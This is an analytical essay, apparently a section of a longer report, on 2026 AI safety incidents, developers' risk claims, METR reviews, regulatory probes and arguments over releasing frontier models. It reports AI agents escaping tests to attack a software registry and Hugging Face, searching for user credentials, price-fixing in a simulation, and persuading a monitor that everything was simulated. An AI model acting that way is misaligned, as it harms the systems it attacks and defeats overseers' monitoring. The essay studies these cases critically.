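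In 2025, Anthropic made an absolute claim about Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, that they posed no significant risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), an assessment by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic considered the risk very low but not negligible. Many smaller failures are compatible with this claim. An agent that deletes a rental company's database does great harm to the company, but that is hardly evidence against the claim. Still, an incident far short of a catastrophe can undermine a premise of the argument behind the claim. For example, if the argument assumes that audits would detect serious misalignment, an audit that gave no warning of the incident weakens it.

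In July 2026, Anthropic stated that the safeguards on its generally available models would have blocked what its models did in the incidents. The incidents could not test this claim because the models involved ran without those safeguards. Anthropic later checked the claim against the records, which mostly supported it. The classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked all three incidents Anthropic had disclosed by then, and those in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of them.

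A blog commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes Anthropic's disclosure of a safeguard failure, a classifier gap that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. The company then retroactively raised its rating of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons.

"We test before release" is the easiest of these claims to keep true and the least informative, because it can be true even if the tests find nothing. All four of Anthropic's incidents happened during such tests, so they confirm that the company was testing but contradict the further claim that the tests were sealed off. Anthropic wrote that running models without safeguards "is safe only if the evaluation is appropriately contained".

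### From small failures to large ones

A model that writes 230 words when its user asked for 200 does not contradict any of the claims in the table. People still argue that if a model ignores a simple instruction, nobody should trust it to follow a grave one, such as an order to stop or a rule against helping to build a weapon. They reason that the same model handles both instructions, so a developer that cannot make it obey in the easy case has presumably not done so in the hard one.

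The usual reply is that missing a word limit and helping with weapons are failures with different causes and different safeguards. A model may miss a word limit because it counts badly. Developers train models specifically to refuse help with weapons and add classifiers as a second safeguard, but they don't use classifiers to check the length of a summary.

Which side is right depends on how much more common the small failure is among models that would also commit the large one than among other models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1% of models would ignore a high-stakes instruction. If 95% of those models miss word limits and 90% of the others do too, seeing a model miss a word limit raises the probability that it would ignore the instruction from 1% to just under 1.1%. If the small failure is instead bypassing a lock on a file, which 60% of the first group and 10% of the others do,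 seeing it raises the probability to 0.006/(0.006 + 0.099), or about 5.7%.

Missed constraints look much more like the first case. Almost every model misses some, and Vasileva found that failures on different conditions in the same task were nearly independent. If missing a word limit hardly predicts whether a model will leave out a required keyword in the same answer, it is unlikely to predict sabotage.

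Overreach is a better warning of serious failures. Anthropic had described milder forms of biased reasoning and recklessness in its system cards before the incidents came to light. Fable 5 rationalized fixing prices in a business simulation, although it had earlier called the practice unethical. Mythos Preview used low-level access to running processes to search for a user's credentials. Anthropic regards the incidents as more severe cases of the same two faults. Fable 5 also has the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which attacked the software registry. Calling these milder failures a warning is a judgement in hindsight, though. System cards list many minor failures, and nobody seems to have counted how many came before something worse.

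Inferring a risk of large failures from small ones is sound only if both have the same cause and that cause still operates when the model can detect that the stakes are higher. The large failures must also be able to get past safeguards. It would help to know whether models that commit more small failures commit more large ones.

Anthropic's reruns are some of the best evidence on whether higher stakes change how models behave, and the results varied by model. Opus 4.7 mostly stopped when a notice forbade access, but signs that the registry was real hardly deterred Mythos 5 until they were unambiguous. Small acts of recklessness by Mythos 5 were therefore a fair but limited guide to larger ones. For Opus 4.7, the safer inference was that the model needed clearer instructions.

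METR wants investigators to collect this kind of evidence after every serious incident. According to the technology news site The Decoder, METR thinks they should ask whether the agent deceived people, whether copies of it colluded, and whether it would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR also wants them to look for the training runs that reinforced the behaviour and check whether the developer's planned fixes address the cause. It acknowledges that this could take weeks or months.

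### How much a clean test record can establish

Small failures are weak evidence of large ones, but passing every test is also weaker evidence of safety than it sounds. Suppose a model passes 10,000 independent tests. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 3 in 10,000. The tests therefore rule out only rates higher than that, at the usual 95% confidence level. Over 100 million uses, a rate of 3 in 10,000 would produce about 30,000 failures.

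| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still compatible | Failures in 100 million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 300 |
| 300 million | 1 in 100 million | 1 |

These are upper limits, and the true rate could be zero. But they are valid only if the tests resemble ordinary use, which is a generous assumption. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a model behaves after release is an open research problem. The tests must also be independent, because ten thousand variations on fifty scenarios provide much less information than ten thousand different scenarios.

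Safeguards can reduce the number of failures that do harm. A monitor that catches 99% of failures, whatever their cause, would let through 300 of the 30,000. More would get through if the model's fault also affected the monitor, as happened when Mythos 5's reasoning persuaded a monitor that everything was simulated. If the monitor missed a fifth of the failures for this reason and caught 99% of the rest, 6,240 would get through (6,000 + 240). A developer that wrongly assumes its safeguards fail independently will overestimate how safe they make the model.

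No realistic number of tests can establish that the risk of a rare catastrophe is "very low", so that rating has to rest partly on other arguments, such as that the model lacks the ability or the access to cause one. The argument that the model lacks the ability gets weaker as capability grows, even if the model behaves no worse. According to the blog commentary on the August report, Anthropic kept its rating of "low" for the risk from AI automating research, but with less confidence, because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests.

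### How Anthropic changed its account of the incidents

In its July post, Anthropic judged its incidents to be "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". (A harness is the software that runs a model through a test.) It reasoned that its models had been misinformed about their internet access and had concluded, "arguably reasonably", that the systems they found were simulated. It added that its newest model, the internal research model, had stopped when it realized its target was real. This was consistent with more advanced models responding better, though Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from three incidents.

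On 31 August Anthropic described the incidents as a failure of operational security and named two alignment issues, motivated reasoning and willingness to take harmful actions. In its September assessment, Anthropic withdrew the basis of the original description, writing that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said it believed. When Anthropic reran the research model from points before the model stopped, most reruns continued the attack, so the model's stopping may have been luck. The July search had also missed a set of records containing the fourth incident, which dated from January, three months before the earliest one in the July post.

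Anthropic attributes the early errors to its wish to disclose quickly. It published its account six days after finding the three incidents on 24 July. That is a reasonable excuse, and the company itself did the work that overturned its statement. Still, each of these corrections reflected worse on Anthropic than the account it replaced. That is a reason to treat any developer's first account of an incident as provisional, especially when the developer blames the test rather than the model.

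Anthropic still maintains two claims from the July account. It believes that the incidents would not have happened if the test environments had been sealed, which is hard to dispute. It also considers the misaligned behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack. The second claim is weaker, because Fable 5's price-fixing involved no hacking and the company names it as an example of the same biased reasoning.

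### Risk ratings and METR's reviews

Anthropic's risk reports turn such judgements into ratings, and METR has reviewed several of them. The February 2026 report rated the risk of a catastrophe from models automating AI research as "very low", but METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), which allowed for changes that Anthropic planned to make, METR objected, among other things, that people give poorly calibrated answers to the kind of survey the report relied on, and that AI could speed up research substantially and dangerously before automating it completely. The rating also covered only Opus 4.6 and weaker models, and Anthropic's partners were already using Mythos Preview by the time METR published its review in May.

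In the August report, Anthropic moved its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". The company was using stronger models by then, so the earlier rating may have been right when it was made. The chemical and biological rating also changed, but the earlier rating had not accounted for a classifier gap that had existed all along. The labels have no numbers attached, so outsiders cannot tell how much riskier "low" is than "very low".

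In the August report, Anthropic also said that AI was making its own research significantly faster, but probably not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR then examined internal data and interviewed staff from mid-August to late October. It concluded that the public version of the report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*.

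METR's main estimate was that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. If AI caused between half and all of the rise from 1 to 1.9, it made progress roughly 1.45 to 1.9 times as fast, which is less than double. METR's estimate therefore does not clearly contradict the statement that Benzinga quotes. METR objected to the public report overall, which it compared with a private version and other unpublished data.

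METR cautioned that the acceleration may apply only to tasks that a program or model can grade, and that the recent gains would look larger than they were if Anthropic had understated its earlier progress. On average, employees using the strongest internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls and interviews, and METR had criticized the February report for relying on similar evidence.

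Outsiders could hardly have discovered the acceleration themselves. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi points out that the released models alone fit a steady pace with a single jump at Mythos, and that the faster trend becomes clear only when unreleased models are included. Anthropic also redacted much of METR's report. Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for its scaling policy, replied that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up research by an amount that was hard to determine. In the statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he acknowledged that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details are commercially sensitive and could show competitors how to go faster.

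METR has also investigated the hacking incidents themselves. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two of its staff and a contractor spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face. According to the report, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the report's conclusions beyond what the text notes. Anthropic's agreement gives METR at least eight weeks, access to records from outside the incident period, and interviews with employees who may share confidential information. In early December the front page of METR's website still listed no report on the Anthropic incidents, so the September account may remain the fullest available.

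METR takes no payment for its assessments and is funded by donations, though companies give it access to their models and let it use them for free. It needs the companies' permission to see anything important, whereas regulators can demand documents.

### Official inquiries

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) began investigating AI companies in the summer of 2026 and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that the agency is looking for possible consumer protection violations and wants documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that the FTC also asked for marketing materials. This request suggests that the agency may compare what the companies told customers with their records. The FTC later demanded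 testimony from Anthropic executives and from people at other AI companies.

Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices, even if the company did not intend to mislead them. A specific claim about safeguards would be easier to test under this standard than "our best-aligned model", which most customers cannot interpret. The FTC has announced no finding against Anthropic or OpenAI. Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives* reports that Anthropic had warned investors in its filings for a stock market listing that it might face disproportionate scrutiny. OpenAI also faces a consumer protection suit from eight states and a nonprofit's suit over the Hugging Face attack. It called the nonprofit's suit completely without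 merit.

In Europe, the dispute is about whether the law applies. Since August, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models, and MLex (2026) reports that the office's first requests for information went to more than 30 companies. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the office found the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests.

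The European Commission received replies from OpenAI and Anthropic on 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the replies, and neither company immediately commented. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.

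The Act exempts the research, testing and development of models that are not yet on the market, although this exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer at the firm William Fry, argues that the law therefore "very clearly doesn't apply" to what happened, and that it is a stretch to treat an agent's escape from a test as putting it into service. Commission officials and people familiar with their plans have suggested several ways round this objection:

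- A company's internal use of a model might itself count as placing it on the market.
- The duty to assess and reduce serious risks lasts from the start of a model's main pretraining run until its retirement, as the Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*.
- Testing is exempt, but the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. An unnamed official gave this view to Euronews, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).
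- The incidents could amount to a failure to assess risks during internal research.

The first reading could bring nearly all internal testing under the Act, while the third would cover only escapes with effects in Europe. Anthropic's models also did not break out of anything, because somebody had left the connection open. The Commission has asked both companies whether the breaches affected European organizations, and the answer may determine whether the third reading covers them. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament who helped negotiate the Act, wants the Commission to settle its interpretation and says judging each incident separately does not give companies legal certainty.

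GPT-6 Astra is newer and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol but overstepped less often in tests, and the same is true of Mythos 5.1 compared with Mythos 5. Bot Mutiny also reports that the Commission's panel of independent scientists warned that more capable models tend to drift further from their design objectives. Given these test results, that warning is too simple as a general rule.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, passed in 2025, forbids developers of the most advanced models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models or about how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own published safety rules. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The Act counts a risk as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously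 injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The rule therefore probably covers a developer's rating of sabotage risk as "very low", but probably not a remark about one deleted database. The Act exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances.

### Whether punishment would discourage disclosure

That exemption matters because these companies supplied much of the evidence against themselves. Anthropic, for instance, found its incidents by searching its own records. A company that expects a subpoena for whatever it finds has a reason to search less thoroughly, or to describe the results too vaguely for others to use. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi credits the August report with revealing alarming facts that Anthropic did not have to disclose. Heavy penalties for such disclosures would favour competitors that never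 searched for incidents.

The strength of this argument depends on what regulators punish. Fining a company because it reported an accident discourages reporting, but fining it for hiding one encourages disclosure. The AI Act requires developers to report serious incidents, and Soares writes that OpenAI failed to file a required report about an episode in May, when its models got out of a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. Elisabetta Righini, a lawyer at Sidley Austin, told The Next Web that misleading answers to the Commission are punishable even without any other breach.

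Scrutiny had not stopped disclosure by the autumn. In September, after the first European requests had gone out, Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into three companies' systems during a security test. This is only one case, though, and the disclosure came before the FTC's subpoenas.

A good-faith exemption like California's would probably cover Anthropic's July account, which was hasty, hedged and corrected within two months. It would be less likely to cover a similar account that a company kept repeating after its own reruns contradicted it.

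## The reasons developers give for releasing powerful models

Anthropic and OpenAI kept releasing stronger models throughout the year they disclosed these failures. Both companies argue that these releases make AI safer as well as earning them money. They say safety research needs the strongest models, less careful developers would build them anyway, revenue pays for research and gives them influence, and gradual release reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. Building a model, using it inside the company and selling it are separate decisions, and an argument for one may not support the others.

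### Safety research on the strongest models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) makes the research argument in detail. In outline:

- **Premise:** The most serious dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability.
- **Premise:** Some safety methods work only on large models, and researchers need to see how methods change as models grow.
- **Premise:** This research needs an institution that can work with large models and also puts safety first.
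- **Conclusion:** A company that cares about safety should build frontier models, meaning models among the strongest in existence.

Later evidence mostly supports the first two premises. The models of 2023 could not have attacked a software registry for thirty hours while generating reasons to dismiss their own doubts, so nobody could have studied that failure in them. But outside researchers have learned a lot from small open models, because they can change one part of the training and measure the effect.

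The argument justifies building a strong model but not selling it, as Anthropic's history shows. The company trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and chose to use it for safety research before offering it to the public. It also needed a capable model, but no customers, for a 2023 project described in Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*. The project aimed to train a version of Claude that deceived its users and then see whether standard training would remove the deception.

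The argument may also have weakened as models improved. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that slowing down in 2023 to study alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". If he is right, safety researchers already have plenty to study. They would need a stronger model only to study dangers that current models don't have, which is a poor reason to develop one quickly.

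### The claim that others will build them anyway

Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way". Not building AI would deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian governments, he argues, and building it too fast would be reckless. The underlying argument is:

- **Premise:** Other developers will build powerful AI whether or not a careful company does.
- **Premise:** The result is safer if a careful company is among the leaders.
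- **Conclusion:** A careful company should stay near the front.

The second premise can fail if the careful company's participation makes everyone go faster. Let *b* be the chance of a catastrophe if a careless company is first to build very powerful AI, and *a* the lower chance if the careful one is first. The careful company has a probability *p* of being first, and its participation raises both risks by a fraction *s*, because everyone has less time for safety work. Competing reduces the overall risk only if

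(1 + s)(p·a + (1 − p)·b) < b

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 10%, *b* is 20% and *p* is one half. If competing doesn't speed up development, it lowers the risk from 20% to 15%. The benefit disappears once *s* reaches one third. If the careful company has only a one-in-four chance of being first, an increase of about 14% cancels the benefit. Nobody knows the real values, and every developer can describe itself as the careful one, which would lead them all to race if they all did so.

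Selling a model probably speeds up rivals more than building it privately does. The revenue pays for a larger successor, and competitors can see what customers want and train their own models on its answers (distillation). The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei wants measures against unauthorized distillation, which suggests he takes this effect seriously.

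Anthropic's main reply is that competition can also spread good practices, which it calls a "race to the top". In an example quoted in thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei says that when recruits join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi objects that Anthropic, by its own example, also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, and that spreading good practices does not make up for this if even the best current ones are inadequate.

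Whether rivals would continue also depends on what they believe. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of a two-player race from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. The outcome depends on the gap between the players, the prize for winning, the harm from losing control, and doubts about whether the prize exists. Both players may pause, both may race, both may prefer to pause but distrust each other, or the leader may pause while the laggard sprints. Anthropic's argument fits the last case best. In the model, the laggard stops sprinting when it comes to see a catastrophe as more harmful, so publishing evidence of danger could do more to stop it than staying ahead.

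### Whether Anthropic promised not to push the frontier

In its 2023 document, Anthropic expressed considerable concern about speeding up other developers. It said that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress", and that it began deploying Claude once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Some critics took this as a promise not to push the frontier with its releases, and some people in the AI safety community say the company's leaders told them this more plainly in private.

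The text contains no such promise. The sentence about the rate of progress explains why Anthropic withholds papers and places no limit on the models it may sell. In the same document, Anthropic calls safety research on frontier models a major reason it exists and describes the trade-off with acceleration as a "balancing act". The commitments it announces are future plans to develop models beyond certain capability thresholds only if they meet safety standards, and to let an outside organization evaluate them.

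There is stronger public evidence that Anthropic changed course than that it broke a written promise. A reader in 2023 could reasonably have expected the company to stay slightly behind the best public models. But its prospectus for investors called a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of releases inherent to staying at the frontier, according to *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026). *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reports that the policy advocate Nathan Calvin also criticized the company for commenting that "you can't do safety from second place".

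### Version 3 of the Responsible Scaling Policy

The dispute over Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy concerns a much clearer commitment. The first version, from September 2023, consisted of if-then rules. For example, if a model could help people make biological weapons, Anthropic had to have stricter safeguards in place. Williams and Freund write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the research blog of the governance organization GovAI, that the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required safeguards in place in time.

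The commitment's escape clause at first covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival about to cause a global catastrophe. Under the second version, Anthropic might also lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made these changes:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
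|---|---|---|
| A model whose safeguards are not ready | Pause, subject to the escape clause | No general commitment to pause |
| Existing protections against help with chemical and biological weapons | Required | Required whatever rivals do |
| Security strong enough to stop theft of a model by state-level attackers | Required at a later threshold | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| Public reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards | Reports on overall risk every three to six months, and a roadmap of non-binding goals |

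Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others continued without strong safeguards, the world could become less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. The policy acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen.

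Anthropic (2026) also gave practical reasons for the change when it announced the new version of its policy. Its tests often could not establish whether a model had passed a threshold, so the results were weak evidence for persuading governments to act. Some of the stricter safeguards might also be impossible for one company to implement alone. The research organization RAND had described its highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible". But Anthropic said the old policy had led it to build better classifiers and had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months.

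Under version 3.0, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that could roughly double the pace of AI progress, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor at that level has strong safety measures and Anthropic's are worse. Neither covers the situation that prompted the change, in which capable rivals with weak safeguards are close behind. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei wrote in November 2026 that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, the first promise will seldom apply.

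Williams and Freund think dropping the pause commitment makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They also argue that a real pause would have been a credible warning, whereas a report that calls the risk too high and then justifies release would attract less attention. They worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments and skip the new reporting. They argue that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should press harder for regulation.

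They nevertheless became more positive. They had doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest policy to one that a company would abandon under pressure. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because that could have halted its work. This is a strong argument for the change, since a risk assessment is less useful if a bad result would have serious consequences for the people writing it.

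In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that its new policy leaves it free to pause whenever it considers this appropriate, but it didn't say when that would be. When Calvin later included version 3 in a list of complaints, Amodei replied by listing costly choices the company had made, including delaying Mythos, adopting strict biological filters, supporting California's transparency law and refusing to sell to companies based in China. thezvi accepts that these choices cost Anthropic a substantial amount, though he thinks other considerations forced several of them. The choices are evidence that the company will give up some revenue for safety, but a binding commitment is supposed to hold even when the cost is much higher.

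### Revenue and influence

Anthropic's founders told investors that they had started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* notes that the company presented the sale of its shares as a step towards reducing those dangers. The argument for this is:

- **Premise:** Frontier research needs enormous amounts of money for computing power and staff.
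- **Premise:** Customers and investors will supply it to a company whose models are among the best.
- **Premise:** A commercially successful company can influence laws and its rivals' habits.
- **Conclusion:** Selling strong models supports safety.

This argument does depend on sales, but only part of the money goes to safety. Wang and Soni report that safety work received about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in a sample week in July 2026. That week may not be typical, and some safety work needs little computing power. Even so, the figure suggests that additional revenue speeds up capability research more than safety research, unless the company changes how it divides the money.

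Anthropic was not short of money either. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi's reading of the registration document for the share sale, reports that the company had raised $141.1 billion by the end of June and still held about $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments. Investors presumably put in money because they expected sales to grow, so the company could not have raised that much as a research institute. But it had agreed to pay cloud providers about $450 billion over seven to ten years, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel.

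Such commitments make it harder to stop releasing models. Anthropic says in its prospectus that new models drive its revenue, and NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday* points out that slower growth could leave the company struggling to cover its fixed costs. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu of the Wharton School says the company is asking investors to fund a race while admitting that "capability could outpace safety". Anthropic pays for safety research with this revenue, but its need for the revenue is also a reason to keep up the pace that makes the research urgent.

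The case for influence is stronger. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have adopted frameworks like Anthropic's, and say these frameworks served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. But OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed Anthropic's example within months of its first policy in 2023, long before Anthropic earned $16.8 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic probably needed some standing in the industry to have this effect, but not revenue on that scale. Influence can also serve a company's own interests. Calvin criticized a draft bill that Anthropic had shared with Congress because it would have overridden significant parts of state law. thezvi thought the draft was stronger than an existing proposal in some ways and weaker in others.

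Anthropic treats safety and commercial success as distinct goals in its filings. It says in one passage that the market will reward reliable and secure AI, but in another, quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, it warns that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Both can be true because customers pay for a model that follows instructions, as OpenAI found with InstructGPT, but gain nothing directly from a delay to secure its weights.

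### Learning from gradual release

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argues for releasing a series of increasingly capable systems, so that nobody has to get a very powerful one right at the first attempt. The argument has three premises:

- **Premise:** Laboratory tests cannot anticipate every use, misuse and failure.
- **Premise:** Mistakes with weaker models usually do less harm than mistakes with stronger ones.
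- **Premise:** People and institutions need experience with AI to adapt to it.
- **Conclusion:** Developers should release models in steps and correct problems along the way.

The first premise is well supported. Anthropic's early review of Mythos Preview missed behaviours that came to light when the company's own staff used the model. But this means Anthropic learned about them without selling the model. Wider release adds users whose work and mistakes differ from those of engineers at an AI company, though a free trial with selected users could provide some of that variety.

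Customers may not realize that they are part of the experiment. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* points to a warning in the S-1 that some capabilities "may not be discovered until after a model has been deployed". Learning about capabilities after deployment is reasonable when failures are visible and reparable, as with a deleted file that has a backup. It works badly when a model hides its mistakes, or when the first failure could be catastrophic, as with help with a biological weapon.

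Release is also gradual only if developers have time to learn from one model before releasing the next. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September and its next models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, 48 days later, on 9 November. When it announced version 3 of its policy, the company said that laboratory trials of biological risk took so long that more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. At that pace, the need to learn from each release is a reason to release less often. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, came close to saying so in July, when he said that developers might have to slow down to give society time "to harden around some of these new capability levels" (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

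### Safe Superintelligence and Microsoft's draft code

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024 on the view that selling products was a distraction. Its only planned product was a safe superintelligence. The company said at its founding that it would work on safety and capability "in tandem", advancing capability as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead. By 2025 it had raised about $3 billion, which shows that frontier research can attract money without customers. That sum was only about 2% of what Anthropic had raised by mid-2026.

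Sutskever's plan treats safety and capability as one engineering problem, which implies that developers cannot easily pursue them separately. But keeping safety ahead of capability requires a way to measure the two separately. The plan also gives up most of what a developer might learn from users. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Sutskever said that he now placed more importance on releasing AI incrementally, which brings him closer to OpenAI's argument. He also signed a July 2026 call for tools to slow AI development, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*.

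Microsoft assumes that capability and controllability will sometimes conflict. Its draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct, from September 2026, ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*. A model must accept shutdown, and must fail a task if it can only finish by working around the rules. This resembles Nayebi's proposal to rank deference above reward.

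The ranking addresses overreach. An agent that followed it would have left the production database alone and reported that it could not finish. Microsoft is therefore willing to leave some tasks unfinished for the sake of control. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, so it is still unknown whether training can produce such a model or how many tasks it would fail. The company plans to use a revised version to guide development from 2027.

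### The calls for a slowdown

Developers began to question the pace of their work in 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June, warned that systems able to build their own successors might make it harder for people to keep control. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reports that the company proposed a globally coordinated pause or slowdown. The following week, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*.

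OpenAI paused its own model training after the attack on Hugging Face, Altman later said. In late July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed for a slowdown. Fortune (2026) lists Amodei and Pachocki among the signatories. Altman did not sign, but said in an interview published the same day that developers might need to slow down voluntarily, according to The Standard's *AI industry slowdown may be needed after security scare leaders warn*.

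In September, Amodei wrote that companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators with the same access as employees, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt to reach agreement with authoritarian governments. Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* reported that Altman agreed about pacing and promised to admit such evaluators too. OpenAI had just delayed the launch of its Astra model to strengthen safeguards, according to *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026).

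Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) objected that this lets others watch the company but does not slow it down. Anthropic's S-1 took the same position in October. As thezvi reads it, the filing said that the whole industry would have to pace itself, and that Anthropic would lose to its rivals unless AI did more of the work of building AI. Sceptics had suspected a business motive since June. Scientific American pointed out that the first call for a pause came days after Anthropic confidentially filed to sell shares.

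On 30 November, eleven days after those shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic, acting alone, had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment. It had also paused general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. He called the delay of at least six weeks "very substantial" for a race this close. Google, whose AI chief had endorsed the September essay, had released four Gemini 4 models since mid-October.

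Tech Trenches replies that no outsider saw the original date, and that Anthropic alone decides when its work is good enough to continue. Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month to investors in its S-1. Because a false statement there would carry legal risk, Tech Trenches accepts that the company postponed something. The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without waiting for its rivals, but it is weak evidence that the company would accept a longer delay if that meant losing its lead.

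A limit on the whole industry would be harder to verify. The New Indian Express notes that satellites could count the missiles covered by the arms treaties Amodei cites, but that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions. Evaluators inside each company would help with verification, so they are more useful than Infobae's criticism suggests.

All these proposals assume that developers can continue safety work while delaying capability work. Under Anthropic's newest rule, for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use it for research on making future models more capable, but may use it for alignment and security work. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days. A proposal quoted by Willison (2026) goes further, in that the developer with the best model would never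 use it for frontier research, but everyone else could. Its proponent says that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition, which is wrong because a rival could use the model to build a better one.

Both rules require someone to decide which research counts as capability work. This is easy to decide for a project to make training cheaper, or for a lock on the weights. It is much harder for training that teaches agents to follow long instructions, since the same training could make them better at building the next model. *Core views* put such work in a separate category, "alignment capabilities", and noted that it is often economically valuable. The 14-day rule exempts it if Anthropic regards it as safety work, so an evaluator checking whether the company was really waiting would have to examine these projects first.

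## One model released in two versions

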